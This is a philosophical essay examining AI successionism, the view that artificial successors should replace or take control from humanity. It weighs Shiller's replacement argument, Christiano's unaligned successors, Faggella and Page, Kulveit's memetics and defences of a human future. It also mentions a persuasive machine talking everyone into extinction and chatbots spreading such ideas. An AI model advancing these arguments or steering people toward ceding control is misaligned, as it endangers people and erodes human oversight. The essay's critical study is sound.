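Shiller begins the defense of the fourth premise with a case in which we harm the future. Suppose a government burns cheap coal for a century and leaves a hotter and poorer world. The policy affects where people work and whom they meet, so after a few generations it also affects who is born. The people living in the heat would never have existed without the coal. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy would be wrong.

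Shiller argues that anyone who thinks it is wrong to ruin the future should also accept a duty to improve it. In both cases we choose between groups of possible people, without changing how well off any particular person is. If it is wrong to choose the worse-off group for a small gain, it is hard to see why we shouldn't choose the better-off group at a small sacrifice. Someone might object that we would be causing harm by ruining the future, but only allowing a worse outcome by failing to improve it. Shiller doubts that this difference matters morally. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything.

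One can condemn burning the coal without accepting this symmetry. The people in the hotter world can complain that others knowingly left them with floods and failed harvests for the sake of cheap electricity. If humanity carries on as it is, people born in 2200 will have ordinary human lives, and none of them could complain that a happier machine doesn't exist instead. Shiller could reply that the people in the hotter world would not exist without the coal, so it is unclear what their complaint is. But many people would still find it reasonable, just as a child born of a reckless affair can complain of neglect.

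#### Objections Shiller considers

One objection is that imperfection makes lives better, since we value achievements that were difficult and might have failed. Shiller agrees, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to waste money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. If some weaknesses improve a life, designers could give them to our successors, and could let each successor live exactly as long as is good for it.

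Another objection is that medicine could perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to build successors from scratch than to repair bodies that didn't evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfect humans would also need food and living space, and humans have already taken over much of the Earth's wild land to provide these.

One objection to replacing humans is that a world with humans in it is more varied, and we wouldn't wipe out gorillas just because another species had better lives. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do. He also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. If we want to preserve the species, he says, we could keep a token number of people in small communities.

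He doesn't seem to notice that this last reply weakens his conclusion. If a few small communities can stay, the argument supports only a much smaller human population, not extinction, and becomes an argument about how to divide resources.

Shiller accepts that some readers will take his conclusion as a sign that one of his assumptions is false. They might say that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view. They might point to something in humans that artificial creatures couldn't have, such as the fact that nobody designed us, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to make that our chief virtue. Or they might doubt that anyone could build conscious machines, or that we could know if someone had. He calls these doubts very reasonable, especially the second.

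### Two views of what makes an outcome better

Shiller doesn't commit to any theory of why future well-being matters. The simplest theory that supports his argument is the total view, on which only the sum of well-being matters, not who has it. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) says that people are containers of value on this view. If a machine can hold more value than a human, and a field that feeds one human could power several machines, the total view favours the machines.

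The person-affecting view is that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. On this view, if we never build the successors, nobody misses out on a wonderful life. But replacement could be worse for people who already exist, such as a couple who long for grandchildren or a poet who hopes that people will keep speaking her language. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson held a view of this kind, and thought that morality calls for making people happy but not for creating happy people.

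This objection to Shiller depends on denying that the successors would benefit from being created. Shiller thinks that anyone with a life worth living has benefited from the choice that led to it. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that to benefit someone is to make her better off than she would otherwise have been, and that without that choice she would not have existed to be well or badly off.

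But the person-affecting view gives humanity little protection. As Narveson accepted, it implies that humanity dying out would not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. It also has trouble explaining what is wrong with burning the coal and ruining the climate, because the people in the hotter world aren't worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who uses the view against Shiller therefore needs another explanation of that wrong.

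### What happens when the numbers grow

The following example uses invented figures to show how the total view deals with doubt about consciousness. Suppose a human life has a value of 50. A successor's life has a value of 90 if successors are conscious and 0 if they aren't, because then nobody is there to live it. Let p be the chance that they are conscious, and k the number of successors who could exist for each human. Replacement has the higher expected total if:

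p × 90 × k > 50

With equal numbers, p must be more than 50/90, or about 56 per cent. The required chance falls as the number of successors rises:

| Successors for each human | Chance of consciousness needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.56% |
| 1 million | 0.000056% |

With a hundred successors for each human, a 1 per cent chance that the successors can feel is enough to justify replacing us. On this reckoning, we should replace eight billion people with 800 billion machines despite a 99 per cent chance that none of the machines would ever feel anything, however much they appeared to love and discover.

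Some writers take far larger numbers seriously. In 1983 the American astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. According to Torres, some writers estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in computer simulations throughout the reachable universe. On these figures, a chance of about 5 in 10⁴⁴ that the digital people would be conscious is enough to justify replacing humanity. Nobody can judge whether a chance is larger or smaller than that. The conclusion therefore depends on a guess about how many computers would fit in the universe, and no evidence about machine minds could plausibly change it.

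The total view would also favour replacing humans with a much larger population whose lives were barely worth living. A hundred successors who are certainly conscious but whose lives are worth only 1 each have a total value of 100, twice that of one human. Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant. Shiller wants successors whose lives are much better than ours, but if numbers alone can justify replacement, the argument doesn't need his claim that they would be better off.

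Even someone who accepts the arithmetic should usually wait. Suppose there are a hundred successors for each human and a 1 per cent chance that they are conscious. Replacing humanity at once has an expected value of 90 for each human replaced. But if we could first find out whether the machines were conscious, and replace people only if they were, the expected value would be:

0.01 × 9,000 + 0.99 × 50 = 139.5

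We would lose very little by waiting, since by Ord's estimate even a million years' delay would put hardly any galaxies out of reach. If we could never find out, waiting wouldn't help, but Shiller's own remark about reasonable doubt would then apply, and giving way would mean betting everyone's future on a question nobody could answer.

#### Whether both could live

The example also assumes that the successors can exist only if they replace humans. On a crowded planet this might be true. Suppose there are enough resources for 100 humans or 10,000 successors. If the successors are conscious, replacing everyone produces a total of 900,000. Keeping one human produces 9,900 × 90 + 50 = 891,050, about 1 per cent less. A strict believer in the total view would still replace the last human. Anyone less strict might think 1 per cent a small loss for ensuring that someone conscious would remain if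 the machines turned out to feel nothing.

Machines would compete with humans much less once they could leave the Earth, as Moravec expects them to. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that used all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. Most of its members might prefer places with no oxygen or rain to corrode them. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that humans keep the solar system.

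If humans and their successors can both exist, the successors' better lives are a reason to create them but not to end ours. Parents who expect their second child to be happier than their first have no reason to give up the first, and they would have to choose between them only if they couldn't feed both.

### Which successors would deserve the future

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers what successors would want, as well as how well their lives would go. In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", he uses "unaligned" for an AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want. He calls such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to produce a future worth more than nine-tenths of what we would expect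 from an aligned AI.

Christiano thinks people confuse whether an AI deserves sympathy with whether its aims deserve support. A machine that can suffer but wants to cover every planet with advertisements should be treated kindly, but it shouldn't be given control of the galaxy. People who welcome AI descendants often picture children who will grow up to make strange art. He thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something that used to be profit is just as realistic. He also fears that companies will build machines that are very good at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

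His distinction reveals a gap in Shiller's argument. The first generation of artificial creatures might have excellent lives, but they would decide what to build next. If they didn't care about well-being, they might fill the world with miserable workers, or with efficient machines that felt nothing. Shiller hopes for creatures who are deeply caring as well as happy, and his argument holds only if later generations remain both.

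Christiano does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example is a civilisation that has evolved inside a computer simulation. It would have a history much like ours, so he thinks we should treat its members as we would want them to treat us. He describes a very strange procedure:

1. Simulate a planet like the Earth, restarting if necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation.
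2. Test whether its people would hand over their own world to another decent civilisation if the alternative were a serious risk of extinction.
3. If they would, show them the real world and give them control of it.

If every civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, and nobody would have to run the risk. The test is meant to exclude people who would accept someone else's world but never give up their own. It could also give selfish people a reason to be generous, because they might already be in such a simulation, being tested.

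Christiano admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI, and warns readers that the whole idea is insane. Still, anyone willing to trust these simulated people would do so because of what they care about and how they treat others, not because of what they are made of. This reasoning doesn't extend to whatever AI a company produces, which would have a very different history.

Overall, Christiano guessed that if people failed to build an aligned AI, unaligned AIs pursuing their own aims would recover about a quarter of the lost value. He said further thought might lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. He therefore recommended building an aligned AI, which would let people think longer and still choose successors later. He considered building a good successor a plausible backup plan.

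Some successors could also be worse than none. Hanson and colleagues expect other civilisations to spread through space one day. If they are right, a machine that cared about nothing good might take over galaxies that one of those civilisations would have filled with worthwhile lives, whereas human extinction with no successor would leave those galaxies free.

### Dying out and being gone

A gentle replacement and a massacre could both result in the same world, with machines and no people. To explain how they differ, Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Similarly, someone may fear the pain of dying without minding the thought of being dead.

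Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. Torres divides views about Being Extinct into three groups:

- On equivalence views, it adds nothing. The badness of extinction is just the badness of the suffering and deaths involved.
- On further-loss views, it is an additional loss, because of what humanity would have gone on to do or enjoy.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better than our continuing to exist. David Benatar holds this view because he thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but he accepts only a voluntary end.

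If a disaster killed more people every day for a week, people holding any of the three views could agree that things were getting worse until the last person died. On an equivalence view, the badness would stop growing at that moment. On a further-loss view, it would suddenly increase, perhaps enormously, and on a pro-extinctionist view, the situation would improve.

Torres leans towards an equivalence view but thinks that extinction would be a uniquely terrible way to die. People often comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, which would no longer be true. But if a machine used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity faded away over 120 years, then on an equivalence view there would be nothing to regret. The view gives no reason either to oppose Shiller's proposal or to carry it out.

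On a further-loss view, whether humanity should give way depends on what we think would be lost and whether successors could supply it. They could work out a complete theory of physics at least as well as we could. If what matters is that somebody can tell right from wrong, as the German philosopher Hans Jonas thought, they could do that too. They might also remember us. But they couldn't continue a family's Sunday dinners, because those depend on its members being there. On the total view, the loss is one of well-being. That usually makes extinction seem a disaster, but if the successors had enough well-being, the same view would imply that humanity should go extinct.

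Different definitions of "humanity" can hide disagreement about whether successors should replace us. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By Bostrom's definition, a machine could kill every human being without causing human extinction, because the machine would count as humanity. Torres observes that two people may therefore both say they want to prevent human extinction when one is working to replace *Homo sapiens* and the other would be horrified by that.

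#### Vilaça's reply

In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres doesn't explain why these three positions are the main ones. Vilaça also objects that Torres bases sweeping claims about transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human beings radically, on two texts by Bostrom. This second objection is fair. But the three positions aren't arbitrary, because anyone who can compare a world without humans to the present one must think it no worse, worse or better. We can't tell from the classification which position a particular writer holds, or whether two writers in the same group have anything else in common.

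Vilaça also has a personal stake in the dispute, because Torres had linked a paper he wrote with the philosopher Andrea Lavazza to "digital eugenics". Vilaça replies that they never proposed replacing anybody. They imagined that humanity was inevitably about to die out, and argued that creating artificial successors who preserved some of what is valuable in us would be better than doing nothing. A dying woman with no family may leave her house to a stranger without thinking that the stranger deserves it more than a daughter would have. Similarly, someone can hope that machines would outlive humanity if it were doomed, and still do everything possible to save it.

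### Who holds successionism, and in what form

The best-known expression of successionism in the technology industry comes from secondhand accounts of remarks by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that in 2015 Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing that digital minds should take over. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* relays the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

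Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, as racism does because of race. A charge of speciesism would be fair against someone who tortured a conscious machine and said it was only a machine. It applies much less clearly to someone who declines to build one, because a machine that doesn't exist has no interests to neglect. If a conscious machine does exist, people can treat it fairly without giving it control of the world.

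Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has made successionism a public cause. He says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor". According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He presented this idea at a symposium near the Golden Gate Bridge, and again in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences.

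At the invitation-only New York meeting, which Vox attended, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, we should let it. But a torch can light another without going out, so the comparison doesn't imply that humanity must give way. It's also misleading because a torch gets nothing from its flame, while a person's experiences can be good for that person, so people don't merely carry consciousness for the sake of whoever has it next.

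Some guests wanted to improve human beings through longer lives or sharper minds, while others hoped for descendants who would no longer be human. A biologist wanted to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. This is a strange sort of survival, because libraries also preserve human writing, and nobody would find that a consolation for losing everyone they loved.

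Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy, and Vox concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Futurism quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people believe AI should take precedence over humans, but that those who do hold positions of great influence. Neither report says how many people hold this view. Unlike Shiller, Sutton and the effective accelerationists base their similar conclusions on accounts of where the universe is going.

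Giving up control is different from giving up existence, as a dispute in late 2026 about "handoverism" shows. In an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, attacked what he called the "silent consensus" that humans will inevitably lose their leading place in the world as companies and governments leave more and more decisions to machines. This could happen without any machine rebelling, and humans might live in great comfort, like passengers in a luxurious car they couldn't steer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied a report suggesting that he wanted people to surrender their freedom to AI. He said that handing government to machines would be a terrible idea even if they governed more efficiently, since autocrats have always claimed to be efficient. He does favour letting AI carry out some whole tasks, such as designing a drug. The people Ball describes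 would have lost control, but they and their children would still exist. Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would die out, though people could make all the important decisions until then.

### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why people find the idea of giving way to AI successors attractive. He treats ideas as competing for space in human minds. Some spread because they help people predict the world, and others because they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between beliefs.

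Kulveit thinks AI creates several conflicts of this kind. An engineer may know the arguments that advanced AI could be disastrous, build it anyway and still want to think of herself as a good person. Many people are sad at the thought of machines surpassing them at everything they do well, and find it painful to think about human extinction. Others grew up believing that technology makes life better, or want to be on the winning side. Successionism relieves all these tensions, because if the machines are our rightful heirs, the engineer is a hero and the future will be good.

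Kulveit says that most of the ideas needed to make this case already exist. People who despise humanity can say that it deserves to be replaced, and people who are proud of opposing racism can extend their sympathy to machines. Others think of AIs as our children, or believe that AI's victory is inevitable. He adds that chatbots may themselves spread milder versions of these ideas by talking to users about partnership or cosmic evolution.

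This might be an accurate account of why people become successionists, but it couldn't show that they are mistaken. A patient may believe her operation will succeed because she can't bear to think otherwise, and it may still succeed. Kulveit says he isn't examining whether successionist ideas are true, although he believes they are false and dangerous. One commenter objected that someone could write much the same article about AI safety. People who warn that machines may kill everyone also get to be heroes, but that doesn't determine whether their warnings are true.

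An explanation like Kulveit's can still weaken the evidence from what AI builders believe. If they would find successionism comforting whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it is little evidence that it's true. Street's argument about evolution and morality works in a similar way. But Shiller doesn't appeal to AI builders' beliefs, so the explanation doesn't affect the strength of his premises.

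Among other objections in an appendix, Kulveit argues that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some kind of succession may one day be desirable, and then behave as if they had defended a much bolder one, that the succession we are likely to get would be good. Shiller's argument illustrates the difference. It concerns creatures that are designed to have excellent lives and are not forced on anyone, so it doesn't support a hurried takeover by whichever machines come out of a race between companies.

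Kulveit also argues that people are far less wise than they could become, individually or together, so humanity should improve its judgment before deciding whether to hand over the world. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity soon would have to use force or trickery. Shiller's conditions rule out force, but a sufficiently persuasive machine might get everyone to agree without threats or good reasons, and their agreement then wouldn't show that they had chosen wisely.

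## The case for preferring a human future

People can want the future to be human without claiming that human beings are the best thing in the universe, or even better than the machines that might replace them. Their attachment to humanity can be much like a mother's love for her son, which doesn't depend on his being the best child. She may know a dozen kinder or cleverer children and still have no wish to exchange him for one of them.

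The AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes AI successors because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She wouldn't have her family sterilised or killed to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only human bodies could have value, but she says her opposition doesn't depend on one.

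Panickssery thinks biology gave her this preference. That may explain why she has it, but it doesn't justify acting on it, because biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, which most try to resist. To defend acting on the preference, philosophers have appealed to loyalty, to the reasons for keeping valuable things that already exist, and to the value of humanity's survival.

### Loyalty to one's own species

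Bernard Williams denied that humanity has any importance to the cosmos, but he thought it was obviously important to us and saw nothing wrong with acting on that. He points out in *The Human Prejudice* that when we hear human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can before we know anything else about them.

People seldom have to put this loyalty into words, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in an argument. Williams imagined a visit from aliens who could. They are reasonable, benevolent and fairly good-looking, and they run peaceful societies much more successfully than we do. They have learned that too much cultural independence, or too much attachment to one's own species, leads to conflict. So they plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and of as many of our customs as necessary.

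Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. A collaborator might appeal to principles that any rational being, human or alien, could accept. Those principles might require only that the two species leave each other alone. But if the species have to live together, the aliens may be able to show that tolerating human prejudices causes injustice. The collaborator's principles would then require humans to give up those prejudices.

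In a darker version of the story, the aliens study our history and conclude that we are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A collaborator who hesitates can't rule out that his reluctance is one more selfish prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left to ask is "Which side are you on?"

This is a challenge more than an argument, since a sergeant in an unjust army could ask his men the same question. Loyalty also can't be the only reason we recoil from the aliens' plan. If they left us alone and removed a peaceful, furry species on another planet instead, most of us would object on that species' behalf. We would think it wrong to remake or remove anyone who begged to be left alone.

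Loyalty matters more in a case like Shiller's, where humanity would die out gradually and without force. A loyal person could admit that the machines would be happier and still want there to be human children.

### The charge of prejudice

Favouring someone because "he's one of us" has a terrible history. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that speciesism violates the principle of equality just as racism does. He asks us to give equal weight to similar interests, so that a pig's pain counts as much as an equally bad human pain. This doesn't require treating all animals alike, since a pig has no interest in voting.

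Singer thinks killing a human being is usually more serious than killing another animal. According to Williams, Singer bases this on capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, and wants us to ask whether each individual has them. By that standard, an intelligent machine could have a stronger claim to life than a human being who had permanently lost all self-awareness.

Williams answers that racists have rarely relied on race alone. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or morally weaker, and these false claims helped keep an unjust system going. People who favour humans don't need such a pretext, and the rescuers at the fire, for example, aren't motivated by the human capacity for language.

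This difference matters less than Williams thinks. Imagine a white employer who says that black people are his equals in every respect and that he is simply loyal to his own. He has told no lies about anyone, but he still treats a black applicant unfairly if he rejects her because of her race.

Williams also asks why self-awareness should be morally relevant when being human is not. If it matters because we prize it, he says, we prize human beings too. If it matters because the universe is simply better for containing self-aware creatures, the answer relies on the cosmic importance he rejects. But he acknowledges that Singer would give neither answer. As a utilitarian, Singer cares about self-awareness because self-aware creatures can suffer in special ways. Someone in pain minds it whatever anyone else prizes, and it is hard to see how her species could make it less bad for her.

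A better reply, from Williams, is that other animals can't ask for reasons or give any, so the only question we face about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. This distinguishes the rule of people over cattle from the rule of some people over others, but it doesn't answer a conscious machine that asks why its interests count for less. Williams himself says anyone who thought of intelligent aliens only as creatures for us to treat in one way or another would have seriously underestimated the problem.

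Williams's view has the advantage of protecting newborn babies and people with severe dementia, whom Singer's criteria may leave with weaker claims. Yet we can protect them without excluding anyone else. Being human may be sufficient for a strong claim on our help without being necessary.

Williams compares the resisters in his story to Basque separatists. A woman can devote her life to keeping the Basque language alive without thinking it better than Spanish or wronging any Spanish speakers, though she would wrong them if she refused to sell them bread. Racism is wrong above all because of what it does to the people it excludes, so loyalty to humanity can escape the comparison with racism only if it respects what others are owed. Williams's answer justifies wanting humanity to continue, but not everything people might do to ensure it.

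### What partiality allows

A father may pay for his own daughter's piano lessons and not another child's, but he may not take the other child's dinner. Likewise, people who lived alongside conscious machines might be entitled to help other humans first without being entitled to ignore the machines.

Suppose a unit of electricity could either heat someone's swimming pool, which is worth 1 to her, or keep a conscious machine running for another year, which is worth 1,000 to it. A person who counts human interests ten times as heavily would value the pool at 10 and the machine's year at 1,000, so he should still give the electricity to the machine. To favour the pool, he would have to count human interests more than a thousand times as heavily, which looks much more like contempt for machines than loyalty to humans. If a human and a machine would each die without the electricity, someone even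 slightly partial to humans would save the human, and few people would blame him.

Robert Nozick argued that if our greater intelligence gave us a right to eat animals, aliens equally far above us would have a right to eat us. Williams wasn't sure that this worked even against meat-eaters, who may care about how much an animal understands rather than how far it falls below us. He added that if the aliens did try to eat us, it would be crazy to stand around debating whether they had the right. That is good advice in an emergency, but people who aren't yet in one can ask how far they would want stronger beings to limit their loyalty to their own kind. We would want them to leave us a share of the world even if they loved their own kind more, and it would be hard to justify refusing the same to conscious machines weaker than ourselves.

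None of this obliges people to build conscious machines, since a machine that doesn't exist has no interests to neglect. But once people had built some, partiality might even be a reason to favour the machines. Parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers, partly because they brought them into the world. People who made conscious beings would have a similar tie to them, and would need a very good excuse for leaving them with nothing. Someone who wants to keep the world's resources for humans therefore has a reason not to create conscious machines.

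### Keeping what already exists

The Canadian political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Cohen was a socialist and wasn't defending the politics of conservative parties. Someone with this bias might oppose tearing down a medieval bridge in her town, even if an architect could build a slightly finer one from the same stones.

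Cohen distinguished two ways in which we can value something beyond the amount of value it contains:

- We can value it as the particular thing it is. Someone who loves the old bridge wants that bridge to stand, and doesn't just want the town to contain as much beauty as possible.
- We can value it because of its special relation to us. A worn wedding ring matters to the woman who wears it more than a better ring would.

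He also thought that people must accept some things as given and not try to remake everything. All three ideas can apply to humanity. Someone might value humanity as the particular species it is, value it because it is her own, or believe that it isn't up to us to reconsider whether humans should exist whenever a better design comes along.

Cohen's view gives us a reason to object to replacement even if it harms nobody. But *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book that contains his essay, describes the bias as non-absolute, so a valuable enough replacement could outweigh it. To use invented figures, if the existing thing is worth 100 and the bias in its favour is worth 20, we should keep it if the replacement is worth 110, but not if the replacement is worth 150.

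Successionists expect their machines to be far better than us, and some expect there to be trillions of them. That many better machines would outweigh any modest bias toward humanity. A defender of humanity would have to say that some things should not be exchanged for anything, however good, as most parents would say of their children.

#### Explanations of the bias

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that people who want as much value as possible can explain away the bias in many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A perfect copy of the bridge wouldn't have carried pilgrims in the fourteenth century. Humanity's history could count toward its value in the same way, and a successor built next year would start without that history.

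This explanation would protect humanity only for a time. The machines would make a history of their own, and if history is just one more value to add up, a million eventful years of theirs might outweigh our 300,000. The paper notes that we may still think there is more reason to preserve historic things than to create new ones, and Cohen's defender needs this claim.

*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) offers a psychological explanation. People become attached to valuable things, and even to things of no particular value, and losing them is painful. A child's battered bear is therefore worth keeping even though the shop has better ones. Hardly anyone would deny that attachment is a reason to keep something. But it would give little support for preserving humanity if the last few people had grown fonder of their machine companions than of one another.

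Cohen's idea also applies to things nobody is attached to. If a miner broke into a cave of crystals that nobody had ever seen, and could grind them up to grow slightly better ones, many people would think she ought to leave them alone. Those who don't share that reluctance will probably suspect that Cohen has turned an understandable bias toward things we love into a principle.

The attitude doesn't favour humans over everything else. Someone who held it would also want to keep a society of conscious machines that had existed for a thousand years. Neanderthals could have used Cohen's argument against making way for us. A defender of Cohen can accept this, because we can be glad that we exist and still think the world lost something when the last Neanderthal died.

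### The value of humanity's survival

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should prevent extinction because humanity itself has final value, or value for its own sake, and the proper response to that value is to try to sustain it. He contrasts this with the view that we should prevent extinction in order to make the number of happy lives as large as we can. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, connects Frick's view with Cohen's, since both can treat humanity as an existing thing of value that we have reason to conserve. He notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, so extinction seems especially horrible because nobody would be left to live on after them.

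The two reasons lead to different conclusions when the same number of lives is spread over different lengths of time. Suppose a trillion equally happy people could live either as a hundred generations of ten billion or all at once, as the last generation. Someone who cares only about the number of happy lives has no reason to prefer the hundred generations. Frick does, because humanity lasts only in that case.

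Frick thinks we can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, objects that this seems to be true of individual humans rather than humanity, since there is only one humanity and nobody could want more than one. But if valuing humans doesn't commit us to creating more, we could value them fully and still let them die out, which isn't what Frick intends.

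Finneron-Burns herself suggests a comparison that helps him. A person who wants to preserve a forest has to let new trees grow as the old ones die, but she needn't plant other forests. Similarly, someone who wants humanity to last has a reason to want some future people, though not as many as possible. The comparison leaves it vague how many people humanity needs, but foresters can preserve a forest even though it is also vague how many trees a forest needs.

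Frick, quoted by Finneron-Burns, adds that humanity should survive "in a flourishing state" rather than grimly soldier on. He thinks humanity has special value because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make and enjoy art. A machine might have all of these. If they are all that matters, Frick's argument supports the survival of beings with those capacities, not necessarily humans, and Shiller could agree with it.

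#### How bad people think extinction would be

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on how ordinary people judge human extinction. The 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students. Most thought extinction should be prevented, but fewer thought it uniquely bad.

The experiments adapted Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars. Participants compared a future with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people, and one where a catastrophe killed everyone. They were classed as finding extinction uniquely bad if they saw a bigger difference between the two catastrophes than between the smaller catastrophe and none. In one sample, only about 23 per cent of participants met this criterion.

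The share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose to about 44 per cent when the species was zebras, and to about 47 per cent when the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. Reminding participants of the long-term consequences also increased the share, and most found extinction uniquely bad when it would rule out a utopian future.

Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people mainly think about the immediate deaths and suffering. When the scenario involved no deaths, about twice as many people judged losing the whole species to be much worse than losing most of it. This fits Frick's view, but also the view that what we would lose is happy lives. The participants didn't consider a world in which worthy machines took humanity's place, so we can't infer from their answers whether that would console them.

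### What would have to continue

A person who wants humanity to survive has to decide what counts as survival. It might mean the continuation of *Homo sapiens*, of a line of descent that began with us, of our culture, or only of the capacities that Frick lists.

Finneron-Burns argues that humanity could end even if the human species survived, and she describes three cases in which she thinks it would. In the first, a disaster leaves so few people that they can barely feed themselves and can never rebuild. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason but leaves their bodies healthy. In the third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny.

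Her own definition combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. It implies that humanity would also end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She suggests appealing to Williams to explain why bodies matter, since it may matter *to us* that humans are the ones who think and make things.

Her case of the wretched lives is hard to accept as she describes it. Prisoners in a labour camp are still part of humanity, however badly their lives are going, and if the worldwide tyranny fell after fifty years, nobody would say that humanity had come back into existence. It seems better to say that humanity had survived in a terrible condition. What humanity needs in order to continue is a separate question from what would make its continuing good.

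Four possible successors show how the different kinds of survival separate:

| Successor | Same species | Descended from us | Continues our culture | Has our capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans after slow biological change | Not in the end | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Uploaded minds | No | Only as copies | Yes | Yes, if conscious |
| Danaher's artificial offspring | No | No | Yes | Yes, if conscious |
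| An unrelated but admirable AI | No | No | No | Yes, if conscious |

#### Slow biological change

Over a million years, our descendants might change so much that they could no longer have children with us. This need not be a loss to anyone, because every mother along the way would belong to the same species as her child, just as every mother did when modern humans evolved from an earlier human species.

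Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the last and approves of the next. She compares this to our descent from apes, and contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but the chimpanzees have no descendants. She also says she would value her children even if they never had children, so she doesn't see earlier generations as mere steps towards later ones.

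Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, find that Cohen's attitude provides no sweeping objection to using medicine or genetics to improve people. It may even favour improvements that preserve valuable human features, such as a drug that prevented memory loss. But they think it may limit how we should make such changes. For instance, parents might reasonably accept a treatment that strengthened their daughter's memory but refuse one that replaced her whole character with a better one.

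#### Uploaded minds

Some people hope to scan a person's brain and run a working model of it, called an upload, on a computer. In the best case, which Finneron-Burns takes from Bostrom, the upload keeps the person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. If everybody were uploaded this way, nearly all of human culture could continue without human bodies.

It is less clear that the people would continue. If a scanner copied a woman's brain without damaging it, she would walk out of the clinic while her copy woke up in a computer. She would be unlikely to agree to be killed just because the copy was doing well. A scan that destroyed her brain would produce the same copy, and it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the copy into her.

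Philosophers disagree about whether people would survive being uploaded. Parfit thought that having a successor with the right psychological connections could be about as good as ordinary survival. If he was right, a world of uploads might be humanity in a new form, but if he was wrong, the original people would all have died and left the uploads as their heirs. Either way, loyalty would give us some reason to care about the uploads, because they would remember our lives as their own.

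#### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher has in mind machines built from scratch, like the android Data in *Star Trek*. They would see the world much as we do and share many of our values, but they would be less vulnerable to disease. Danaher argues for creating them as follows:

1. The lives of those who come after us are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
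3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that others will come after us.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to secure the kind of future that gives our lives meaning.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

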